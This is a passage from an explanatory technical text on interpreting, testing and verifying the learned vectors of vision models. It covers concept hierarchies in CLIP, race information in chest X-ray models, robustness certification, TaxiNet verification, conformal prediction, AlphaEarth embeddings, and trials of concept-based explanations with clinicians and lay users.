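This is weak evidence. Each comparison used ten overlapping divisions of one dataset, which are not independent experiments. With ten pairs, the next larger p-value possible in this test is 0.064, so both results are barely significant. An unrelated third concept might also have reduced the score, but Parisini and colleagues report no such comparison. Most importantly, they already knew what was missing, and they don't report whether the most frustrating direction would have led someone to think of "intensity" or "solid wings".

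The theory also assumes that concepts are normally distributed quantities that combine linearly, and that the model extracts them from the vector with a linear map. The measure works only if the autoencoder has found a direction for the missing concept, which may not happen if the concept is rare. For now, a high score is a reason to examine the direction that produced it, using the tests for naming an autoencoder's entries.

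### Comparing two hierarchies

An ontology also sorts concepts into broader ones, and a network may group things differently. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, extract such a grouping from CLIP in three steps:

1. Compute a text vector for each class, such as "a photo of a cat".
2. Merge the closest vectors into groups, then merge the groups until only one remains. The average of a group's vectors represents the broader concept.
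3. Name each broader concept by finding the closest text vector among candidates from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts.

They tried this on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. To test a hierarchy, they classified each photograph by starting at the top and repeatedly choosing the closest branch. With a large version of CLIP, this was right 92% of the time, versus 95% when they compared the photograph directly with the ten classes. Most of the large model's groupings looked sensible. A smaller version, given class names without "a photo of a", was right only 46% of the time. Its hierarchy first separated vehicles from other things, and then "meat" from things that weren't.

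Keser and colleagues then compared CLIP's own hierarchy with a human one. They added each class's broader concepts to its description, as in "animal, pet, cat", and classified the photographs again. With labels from WordNet, a database of word meanings, the large model's accuracy fell from 95% to 52%. With labels from the model's own hierarchy, it was 92%, so longer descriptions alone don't explain the drop.

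They take this as a sign that CLIP's knowledge conflicts with parts of WordNet or lacks them. Unfamiliar wording could also be responsible. CLIP mostly misclassified the classes whose added labels included technical terms such as "non-mammalian vertebrate", which few people write in a caption. CLIP might group frogs and birds exactly as WordNet does and still fail to recognise the phrase. Repeating the test with plain words for the same hierarchy would help separate the two explanations.

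A mismatch between the network's groups and human categories can still be informative. If a network groups cats with dogs and horses with frogs, it may be sorting animals by whether they appear indoors or outdoors. For a robot on a ship, someone could check whether thermostats are grouped with other temperature controls or with items stored on the same shelf. But the method assumes that a broader concept lies at the centre of its members, and merging groups produces a hierarchy even if the network doesn't have one. The method also names every group from a list of human concepts, so it can't identify a concept for which people have no word. A large distance between a group and its nearest name would at most suggest such a concept.

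### Adding the missing concept

When someone finds a gap in the ontology, adding a concept is the best response if people can define the concept, label it reliably and accept it as a reason for the decision. Suppose a robot's vectors separate good thermostats from failing ones by a faint discolouration that the ontology lacks. If engineers recognise the discolouration as heat damage, they can add "heat-damaged" to the ontology with its causes and consequences, and the robot can then report heat damage as a reason for its decision.

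Besides naming the new concept, the designers need labelled examples of it, and they may need to revise rules written on the assumption that the old list was complete. They should also run the random-label check on the new concept, since an improvement that remains when the labels are shuffled has nothing to do with heat damage.

### Removing the information

Removal is right when the information shouldn't influence the decision and designers can remove it without losing evidence that should influence it. The shelf a part lies on is a good candidate. So is race in the diagnosis of a collapsed lung, but Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove it from medical images, because they couldn't isolate it in any region or level of detail.

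Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose disease from chest X-rays preprocessed in one of three simple ways. They cropped each image to a box around the lungs, masked everything except the lungs and a margin around them, or enhanced the local contrast. They then measured how well a classifier could predict race from the networks' feature vectors. The table gives the AUCs on X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training images. The last column is the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

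| Image | Race | Diagnosis | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Masked | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Contrast enhanced | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Masking removed the most information about race, but it made diagnosis worse and left the difference between groups about the same. Cropping did better on both counts, but its advantage disappeared on new patients from the original hospital, where race was as readable as before and the difference between groups was slightly larger. Enhancing the contrast hardly changed how readable race was, but it slightly narrowed the difference between groups at both hospitals. A lower race score therefore doesn't prove that a network has become fairer.

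*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces the remaining differences to another possible cause, the use of one decision threshold (the score above which a model reports disease) for all patients. Removing race from the vectors wouldn't necessarily correct this. An agent that also receives other records may still be able to infer race, since Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Gichoya and colleagues recommend checking results separately by race, sex and age, which requires hospitals to keep recording race even if the model shouldn't use it.

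Removing a pattern merely because nobody can name it is harder to justify. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described helped networks classify ordinary photographs, and Buckner notes that training without them lowered accuracy. Training without them also made the networks harder to fool, so removing them makes more sense where someone might tamper with the images.

### Keeping it and declaring the explanation partial

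Some information is useful and, as far as anyone can tell, legitimate, but has no name. Buckner's example is protein folding. The network AlphaFold beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins, and later work suggested that such success might depend on complex patterns spread along the whole chain of amino acids. Scientists can check a predicted shape in the laboratory, so discarding the patterns because nobody understands them would reduce accuracy for little benefit.

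An agent that keeps such information should report how much its named concepts leave unexplained. Suppose the robot identifies a part as a thermostat and gives "metal housing" and "round dial" as its reasons. If classification would be 70% accurate using those two concepts alone and is 95% accurate using the full vector, the explanation should include both figures. An open side channel makes this comparison easy.

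This is the wrong choice when the person affected has a right to contest every reason for the decision, as with a refused loan, or when the unnamed information might be a proxy for something the decision must not use. In these cases, the designers should either restrict the agent to its named concepts and accept the lower accuracy, or leave the decision to a person.

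## Testing and verifying vectors that cannot be read

If nobody can reliably name what a vector contains, people can still collect evidence about the agent that uses it. They can try to prove that the agent behaves correctly, or count how often it doesn't. But a proof needs an exact statement of correct behaviour, which is very hard to write for an agent that relies on camera images.

### The specification problem

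Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, translate a road-safety rule into logic:

always (pedestrian ⟹ within 5 seconds, speed = 0).

Software can easily check the speed. But the network receives only pixels, so the software also needs a condition on the pixels, or on the vector computed from them, that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that condition, which is why engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians.

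Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, faced this problem with an Audi network that works out where a car should drive next. They trained an extra classifier, attached near the network's output, to recognise the property they wanted to reason about. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls networks used this way "specification networks" and suggests that regulators or testing bodies could supply them.

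A specification network is another concept link, so it needs the same tests. A proof that uses the network doesn't cover the pedestrians the network misses, and two networks trained on similar photographs may well miss the same ones. The advantage is that one organisation could test it thoroughly and every manufacturer could then use it.

### Proofs around a single image

Robustness certification avoids defining "pedestrian". It starts from one image x and tries to prove that

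f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ that changes each pixel by at most ε,

where f is the network's answer. The proof covers more images than anyone could test, and within the limit ε it rules out the imperceptible alterations that Ilyas and colleagues used. It doesn't establish that f(x) is right. If the network overlooks a pedestrian in x, the proof guarantees that it will overlook her in all the neighbouring images too.

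The neighbourhood is also small. Suppose ε is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If a pedestrian in a black coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a white wall, some pixels at the edge of her coat change by about 255, so the proof does not cover the next frame of the video.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify changes that people can describe in words, using models like CLIP. Two texts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", give two vectors that span a plane. The method splits an image's vector into a part in that plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥, then rotates only the first part:

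γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. Each class's score along this path is a constant plus multiples of cos φ and sin φ, so one can solve exactly for the points where the answer changes. In one example, with the path scaled to run from 0 to 1, the answer changes from "gyoza" to "samosa" at 0.77. When the second text describes a soft photo instead, it changes to "dumplings" at 0.63.

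These results are exact for vectors, but they apply to photographs only if making a real dumpling more triangular moves the vector of its photograph along the same path. Yang and colleagues also assume that an image's cosine similarity to a text measures how strongly the image has the property the text describes, which is doubtful for properties that CLIP scores badly. The method therefore seems more useful for finding likely confusions than for ruling them out.

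### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, verified an aircraft-steering system without interpreting its network at all. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet looks at a taxiway and estimates how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it is heading. A controller then steers the plane. The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often each true position leads to each estimate, measured on 11,108 images. This is the part for heading:

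| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0.0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

With simple rules for the controller and the plane's movement, the system can be modelled as a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. Standard software can then calculate the chance that the plane ever strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees from it.

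The first two steps can be calculated by hand. A plane on the centre line and heading straight should continue straight. With the published error rates for heading and distance, it does so 61% of the time, turns left 12% of the time and turns right 27% of the time. After a right turn, the chance that it turns right again and exceeds the permitted angle is 3.7%. After a left turn, a second left turn that exceeds the angle almost never happens. The chance of an excessive turn within two steps is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

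This guarantee assumes that the 11,108 images are independent samples of the conditions the plane will meet, and that those conditions never change. The chain also draws a new error at every step, but glare on a real taxiway could cause the same misreading in many consecutive frames. The plane might then keep turning the same way, and the calculated risk could be much too low.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much the fixed conditions matter. They divided the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that the network read the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then took a plane with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight, and calculated the highest chance that it would stray too far from the line over two periods of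 20 steps.

| Light in the two periods | Highest chance of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark. Watson and colleagues can also bound the risk when nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. If the chance of error in each period is at most ε, and each period leaves the plane in a state from which that limit still holds, the chance over k periods is at most

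1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With ε = 3%, the bound over ten periods is 26%. This guarantee assumes that someone has listed every relevant condition and collected representative images of each. For example, data from bright and dark taxiways do not provide error rates for snow.

Peper and colleagues address the move to a new environment. They replace each error rate with a confidence interval and calculate the risk for the worst rates within those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that its error rates fall within the old intervals. This gives a nested guarantee, such as 90% confidence that the model still applies and, if it does, at least a 95% chance of a safe run. They report the first number as its median over all the system's states, because states with little data would otherwise lower it. The median can be high even when the model is wrong about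 nearly half of the states, which could include the dangerous ones. They have tested the method only on a synthetic task and on "mountain car", a standard toy problem.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In another approach, *Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces the camera with a decoder, a second network trained to generate the image for a given position. The specification can then refer to positions, which are easy to define, and the verifier analyses the decoder and the perception network together.

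*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated car that must brake before it hits an obstacle. The paper divides the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every start in it, whatever sequence of images the generator produces. Unlike the TaxiNet calculation, this check therefore doesn't assume that errors in successive frames are independent.

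Verification with an existing greyscale generator succeeded for 6,536 cells and found failures in the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. Most of the failures are probably not caused by the network. At the benchmark's full braking, about 7.9 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 metres to stop. By the same calculation, about 32% of all the starting states leave too little room for any controller to stop the car.

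The guarantee holds only for the generated images, and no proof connects them to images from a camera. This limitation looks serious because the generator used for the complete result scored only 0.449 for structural similarity to unseen frames from the simulator, where 1 is a perfect match. A colour generator whose inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting scored 0.823, but only 4,677 cells had been verified with it. Another 1,825 were undecided, nearly all because they had not yet been analysed.

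The colour test also required a simpler perception network. In a separate comparison, ten hours of computing verified 120 cells with a simple network but only 10 with the benchmark's original network, which measured distances more than twice as accurately. A manufacturer that insisted on a proof might therefore have to accept a less accurate perception network.

### Specifications written in concepts

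Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, let people write specifications in ordinary concepts, such as

predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears.

This requires that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the image's vector matches "wheels" more strongly than "ears". They tested an image classifier with ten classes in four steps:

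1. Fit a linear map from the classifier's 512-number vectors to CLIP's vectors for the same images.
2. Average CLIP's text vectors for several captions about wheels to get a direction for "wheels", and do the same for the other concepts.
3. Draw a box around the vectors of the images that the classifier calls trucks, using the lowest and highest value of each number.
4. Ask a solver to find a vector in the box that the classifier calls a truck but that matches "ears" at least as well as "wheels".

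The specification compares the cosines between an image vector z and two concept vectors. Both cosines involve z, so its length cancels and the comparison becomes linear: z · q₁ > z · q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the unit vectors for the two concepts. Each check takes seconds, and if no vector in the box violates this inequality, the specification holds for every image whose vector falls in the box, including images nobody has taken yet.

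A failure is harder to interpret because the box also contains combinations of values that may never occur together, so the solver's counterexample may not correspond to any possible photograph.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is sound only if the map and CLIP measure the concepts correctly. The map accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images. The expected rules for trucks mostly held on real photographs, but those involving the concept "text" held less often. In one case, CLIP correctly classified a plane that the classifier had misclassified as a ship, and the classifier's vector was still classified as "ship" after mapping. They count this as a failure of alignment, but the map may have preserved the classifier's mistake, as an auditor would want.

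For the pedestrian rule, their language would define "contains a pedestrian" as matching "pedestrian" more strongly than every irrelevant concept on the list. A man half hidden behind a van might not meet that definition, in which case the rule would not require the car to stop for him.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the concepts behind a prediction by erasing concepts from a vector and running the rest of the classifier again. They search for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the answer when all other listed concepts are erased, and for the smallest sets whose erasure changes it. For some photographs, "harbour" was enough to keep the answer "ship", and "forest" was enough to keep "deer". These results would alert a reviewer that the classifier may be relying on the background.

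For these explanations, Canizales and colleagues assume that erasing one concept leaves the others intact, though they admit this is not always true in practice. A thorough search of 18 concepts must try all 262,144 combinations. To avoid this, they also assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original answer into a different one. They report evidence for this but no proof. The method also erases only listed concepts, so everything else in the vector remains. "Forest" is therefore enough only together with whatever the list leaves out, which might include the deer's outline.

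### What a clean test record proves

Counting errors requires no access to the vectors, but people often read too much into a perfect score. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If an agent handles 3,000 test cases without an error, one can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 0.1%, because an agent with a higher error rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. For n cases without an error, the upper limit is approximately 3/n. Peper and colleagues use the two-sided version of this interval, which would give 0.12% for 3,000 cases.

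Even an error rate of 0.1% may be too high, because a car that meets 1,000 pedestrians a day could fail to stop for one of them every day.

The cases must also be independent. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but they might all show the same pedestrian. If the 3,000 frames came from 30 separate encounters, the safer calculation uses n = 30 and gives a bound of 9.5%.

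The bound also applies only to cases drawn from the same conditions as the test. If 2,900 of the cases were in daylight and 100 at dusk, the overall bound is still 0.1% for that mixture, but the bound for dusk alone is about 3%. The test provides no bound for snow, which it did not include. This is why tests on data collected by other people in other places are so valuable. Developers should not adjust the agent after seeing those results and then report the same test again, because the data would no longer be independent of the agent.

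An error with a count of zero in the TaxiNet table may still occur. The network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, but the true rate of this error could still be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues left such unobserved errors out when they calculated their confidence intervals.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An agent could avoid some errors by refusing to act on inputs unlike those in its tests. It could detect such inputs with a distance threshold like Krishnaswamy and Ghaffari's, which designers might set so that 1% of familiar images trigger an alarm. The threshold would still miss the pressure switch, because the switch's vector is close to the thermostat's.

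Păsăreanu and colleagues used a different check, based on patterns of neuron activity that had accompanied large errors. When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after several failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and accuracy on heading rose from 70% to 76%. By their published counts, the check removed 1,143 of the 3,333 heading errors, along with 840 correct readings, so about two-thirds of the errors still passed. Their model also assumes that each image passes or fails independently of the others, which makes ten failures in a row about a one-in-30-million event, though in fog such a run might be normal.

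In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used Mangal and colleagues' concept comparisons to detect classification errors. For each image, their detector records which of 18 concepts outrank which others, then checks whether the pattern is more like those of correctly or incorrectly classified images. It was about 80% accurate, both for ordinary errors and for images altered to fool the network.

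When errors are rare, an alarm that flags a classifier's likely errors is less useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 33 of 1,000 images, about the rate Mangal and colleagues reported, and the alarm is 80% accurate on both right and wrong answers. It would catch 26 errors but also flag 193 correct answers, so only 12% of its alarms would point to actual errors. Among the images it didn't flag, the error rate would be about 0.8%, down from 3.3% overall. This may be worthwhile if a person can quickly check the flagged images, about a fifth of the total, but not if each alarm makes a car brake.

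### Conformal prediction

If a network returns only one name, users can't tell how close the alternatives were. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of names that contains the right one with a probability the user chooses, and it works with any network.

Suppose a ship's robot must include the right name at least 90% of the time. Its designers photograph 19 parts that played no role in training. For each photograph, they calculate 1 minus the cosine similarity to the stored vector of the correct part, then sort the 19 results. The rank they need is

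k = (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18,

rounded up if necessary. If the 18th smallest result is 0.10, the robot will include every name whose stored vector is within 0.10 of a new photograph's vector.

In the earlier example, the photograph of the pressure switch had a cosine of 0.93 with "thermostat" and 0.91 with "pressure switch". The distances are 0.07 and 0.09, so the robot reports both names, and Daniel knows to check. The robot leaves out a part at a distance of 0.20.

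The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks that doesn't depend on what the numbers in the vector mean. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 19, its distance to the correct name is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18.

With only 19 photographs, the designers couldn't demand 99%, because the required rank would be 20. They would need at least 99. The 90% is also an average over all parts. If pressure switches make up 5% of the stores, the robot could omit the right name every time it sees one and still meet the target. If the robot moves to a ship with different lighting, the argument no longer applies.

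*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Turnquist, 2025) combines such bounds with proofs about a whole control loop. This is difficult partly because small risks accumulate over many steps, as they do when a conclusion needs several identifications. A single bound also has to allow for the worst situations, even if the network is much more accurate in others. The method divides the system's states into regions and calculates a separate bound for each, which gave less conservative results in two case studies. Each region needs enough test data of its own.

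### Maps made from 64 numbers

People already use unreadable vectors to map the Earth. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEarth Foundations, a model that summarises a year of observations of each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. According to *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026), the model was trained on about three billion observations, including satellite images, radar, climate records and Wikipedia text, and the published vectors cover 2017 to 2024. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) lists the model as closed, unlike its rival TESSERA. Users can download the vectors, but they can't run the model on an altered image to see how the numbers change, so they depend heavily on outside validation.

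To make a crop map, researchers collect places where someone has recorded the crop, look up the vector for each place, train a small classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. These vectors are far from independent. One square kilometre contains 10,000 vectors but perhaps only 20 fields, and 3,000 correct predictions could all come from one large wheat field. *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026) reduces this problem by removing duplicates and using one vector from the centre of each field. Neighbouring fields still share soil, weather and often a farmer, so a stricter test would hold back whole regions.

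A classifier trained on one year's vectors may also fail after a drought. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) tests transfer between years and adds independent validation by people, which can catch any mistakes shared by the training and test labels.

Good results for crops don't carry over to every use. *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (2026) used the vectors to predict indicators of city life. On average, they explained roughly 42% to 60% of the variation, depending on the subject. Two other models with much longer vectors did worse, but around half of the variation was still unexplained, which is too much for a city that wants to replace a survey.

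Researchers have also tried to find out what the 64 numbers encode. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) sorts them into "specialists", each associated with one type of land cover, and shared numbers, each associated with several. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier dictionary that links individual numbers to environmental properties, but argues that researchers should now study how all 64 work together. The dictionary may still be useful because everyone downloads the same published numbers, but every entry would need retesting if the model were retrained.

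Some of the numbers respond to things that no land-cover list includes. In *NeurEO*, van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026) used neuroscientists' methods for studying brain cells and found a response that distinguishes the northern edges of woods from the southern ones, possibly because of shade. A map whose only classes are "woodland" and "grassland" can't show this distinction, but its classifier may still use it. Anyone who relies on such a map could check whether its errors are more common on one side of a wood than on the other.

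## Deciding how far people may rely on the agent

Tests can show how often an agent is right without showing why. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough when a mistake could injure someone. Some want people to be able to follow the agent's reasons, while others would accept a good record of results, as doctors do with many medicines.

### The case for understanding

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions need models people can understand from the start, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. An added explanation will sometimes mislead people unless it always matches the model, in which case they could use the explanation and discard the model.

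*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) applies her objection to skin cancer. Suppose a heatmap shows that a network diagnosed melanoma mainly from the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious pattern there will assume that the network responded to it. But the heatmap shows only where the network responded, and it might have responded to something else in the same area, such as a surgeon's pen mark.

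In a related argument, McShane and colleagues expect people to trust LEIAs because people can inspect the agents' knowledge and the traces of their reasoning. This is a prediction about how people will feel, and people can also come to trust an agent that is often wrong.

However, an understandable model may make more mistakes. Rudin argues that such models are often just as accurate, but her best evidence concerns data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of previous offences, rather than pixels. The clothing experiment by Kalampalikis and colleagues showed that a model limited to its named concepts can make many avoidable errors.

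How much accuracy is lost by requiring a model to use human concepts depends on the list of concepts. Chanda and colleagues built a classifier that looks for characteristics dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network of the same design. The requirement didn't reduce accuracy because dermatologists had already worked out what to look for, but few tasks have such a good list.

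Rudin's side can also reply that people notice and correct more mistakes when they understand a model, so people using the model may do better even if the model alone is less accurate. Trials with real users can test that claim.

### The case for a track record

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never required this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still unclear why lithium stabilises mood. Patients benefited because experience and trials had shown that the drugs work.

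A plausible explanation can do harm. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that can precede sudden death. A trial reported in 1989 found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than those taking a placebo.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek gave the argument a general form in 2018, which they call computational reliabilism. It builds on the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They wrote about computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. On their account, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

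- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program computes what its designers intended, and validation compares its results with the world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result holds up when they change the model's assumptions.
- **A history of successes and failures.** This covers earlier uses of the same methods.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the methods and the results.

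None of these requires anyone to interpret a vector, which makes the account attractive for agents with learned perception. Its hardest problem is deciding which record applies. The aircraft network that Watson and colleagues tested was far less accurate in dark images, so a pilot who relied on its overall record at dusk would overestimate its accuracy. Someone has to know that lighting matters before they can collect the right record. Past records are easier to apply to medicines, because every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule, whereas a retrained network is in effect a new product.

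A defender can reply that testers don't need to understand the vectors to suspect that darkness affects a camera. They can divide the trials by lighting, as drug trials divide patients by age, and keep counting errors after the agent enters service. This works for conditions somebody thinks of. Van der Plas and colleagues found that AlphaEarth's vectors respond to the northern edges of woods, which this method would probably have missed. Studying the vectors can reveal which groups of cases to test separately, so even people who care only about the record have a reason to do it.

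A user also has to decide about a single case, which a record of many cases can't settle. If the robot is right 95% of the time, Daniel still doesn't know whether the part in his hand belongs to the other 5%. Chanda and colleagues make a similar point against researchers who would rely on thorough validation alone. They agree that validation matters but argue that clinicians also need to judge each diagnosis. That is a strong argument for explanations if they help people judge individual cases.

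### Does a concept label describe the model?

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) questions whether an explanation such as "it has a round dial" describes something inside the model. The paper separates two senses of "represent". In the functional sense, a pattern of activity represents something if it plays a suitable role in producing the network's behaviour. In the relational sense, part of a model stands for part of the world, as a line on a map stands for a road.

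Duede accepts that a whole network represents its subject in the relational sense, since people define its inputs and outputs by things in the world. But he sees no good reason to believe, in general, that its units, layers or weights stand for particular aspects of that subject. He compares networks to a physics model that treats a fluid as if it existed only at points on a grid. The model reproduces large-scale patterns of flow, but that is no reason to conclude that real fluids exist only at grid points.

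Duede considers two main arguments for the opposite view. The first is that each layer builds complex concepts from the simpler ones in the layer before. He replies that layers combine numbers, and that calling those numbers concepts assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. One of his examples is a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a compound. Researchers found that its first layer grouped chemical elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that it had learned essential knowledge of chemistry.

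The second argument is that the network spreads each concept over many units. Duede answers that if every unit helps to represent everything, changing one weight changes what they all contribute. Retraining the network would do the same, so there is little reason to expect a single unit to have a fixed meaning.

Experiments that change a vector challenge this conclusion. In Murphy and Brostow's, for example, adding an "elephant" direction changed a model's answer. Their evidence also concerns a direction, which can have a meaning even if no single unit does. Duede could reply that the experiment establishes only a functional role. The direction makes the model output "elephant", but it might represent grey skin or the scenery that usually surrounds elephants in photographs.

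That reply seems right, but it matters less for reliance than for science. For Daniel to rely on the statement "this is a thermostat", it must be true of the part in front of the camera. Tests on labelled parts can support this whether or not anything in the network represents thermostats. To give "round dial" as the robot's reason, someone must also show that changing the network's information about the dial changes the answer. Neither test shows how thermostats work. If engineers named a direction "heat damage" because it separates failing thermostats from good ones, they would still have to examine the parts to find out whether heat had damaged them.

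### Trials of explanations in users' own terms

*Trust in Vision-Language Models* (Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues, 2025) calls trust appropriate when it matches how trustworthy the system is. People whose trust is too high or too low rely on the system too much or too little. An increase in trust can therefore be good or bad, and a trial has to measure accuracy separately to find out which.

Chanda and colleagues had 116 clinicians diagnose images of melanomas and moles, first alone, then with a classifier's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and reasons. The reasons were characteristics dermatologists use, with marks showing where the classifier had found them. The diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the reasons raised their trust in the classifier by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but their accuracy rose only to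 73.2%, which was not a significant difference.

The clinicians also agreed with the classifier slightly more often once they saw its reasons. When it was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, though the increase could have been due to chance. Their trust ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.80 when they didn't, so the ratings may partly measure agreement.

A second trial, reported by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had a better result. It tested 76 dermatologists on 16 images each. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis to 82.7% when they also saw its explanation, or about one more correct diagnosis for every 36 images. They judged the same images both times and always saw the explanations second, at least two weeks later. Practice could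 therefore account for some of the gain, although the researchers cite evidence that doctors remember few medical images.

The classifier has one output for the diagnosis and another for the characteristics, so a characteristic it reports may not have influenced its diagnosis. The explanations may have helped dermatologists by directing them to a part of the mole that deserved a second look, but that isn't the understanding that Rudin wants.

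Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two larger trials with 705 people in total. In one, people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. Some worked alone, and the others saw the model's answer. Some of those who saw the answer also saw six concepts, such as "striped chest", and one group could change these concepts. Each person saw eight birds that the model got right and two that it got wrong. The table shows how often people were right. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages, and rounding could shift them by up to five points.

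| Help from the model | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and concepts people can change | 83% | 89% | 60% |

Every kind of help improved people's accuracy when the model was right and appeared to reduce it when the model was wrong. Only the improvement was statistically significant.

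In the other trial, which asked people to spot fraudulent emails, the concepts did help people reject wrong advice. People who saw fixed concepts such as "time pressure" were right on 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. Perhaps people know enough about suspicious emails, but not about sparrows, to notice when a listed concept doesn't fit.

About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Without them, accuracy on the birds was 86%, significantly better than with the answer alone. This comparison is weakened by the possibility that people who try out the concepts are also more careful. Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding such people made no difference with the emails, but care may matter more with birds.

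The concepts had no significant effect on overall trust in either trial, and people who used the interactive concepts rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice. Accuracy still rose here. In the first skin trial, people trusted the model more but had no clear gain in accuracy. A supplier's survey showing that users are satisfied is therefore poor evidence that the supplier's explanations work.

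An agreement rate that matches the model's accuracy isn't enough to show that people's trust is well judged. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology a concept model that was right on seven of ten images. The doctors agreed with its first answer 81.8% of the time when they changed none of the concepts and 65.6% of the time when they changed some. Furby and colleagues take the second figure as a sign of better-judged trust because it is closer to 70%.

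Two doctors can agree with the same number of answers and still differ in accuracy. If seven of ten answers are right, one doctor could accept only those seven and get every image right. Another could accept all three wrong answers and four right ones, and get only four images right. The doctors' measured accuracy was almost the same whether they changed concepts (78.6%) or not (78.0%).

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

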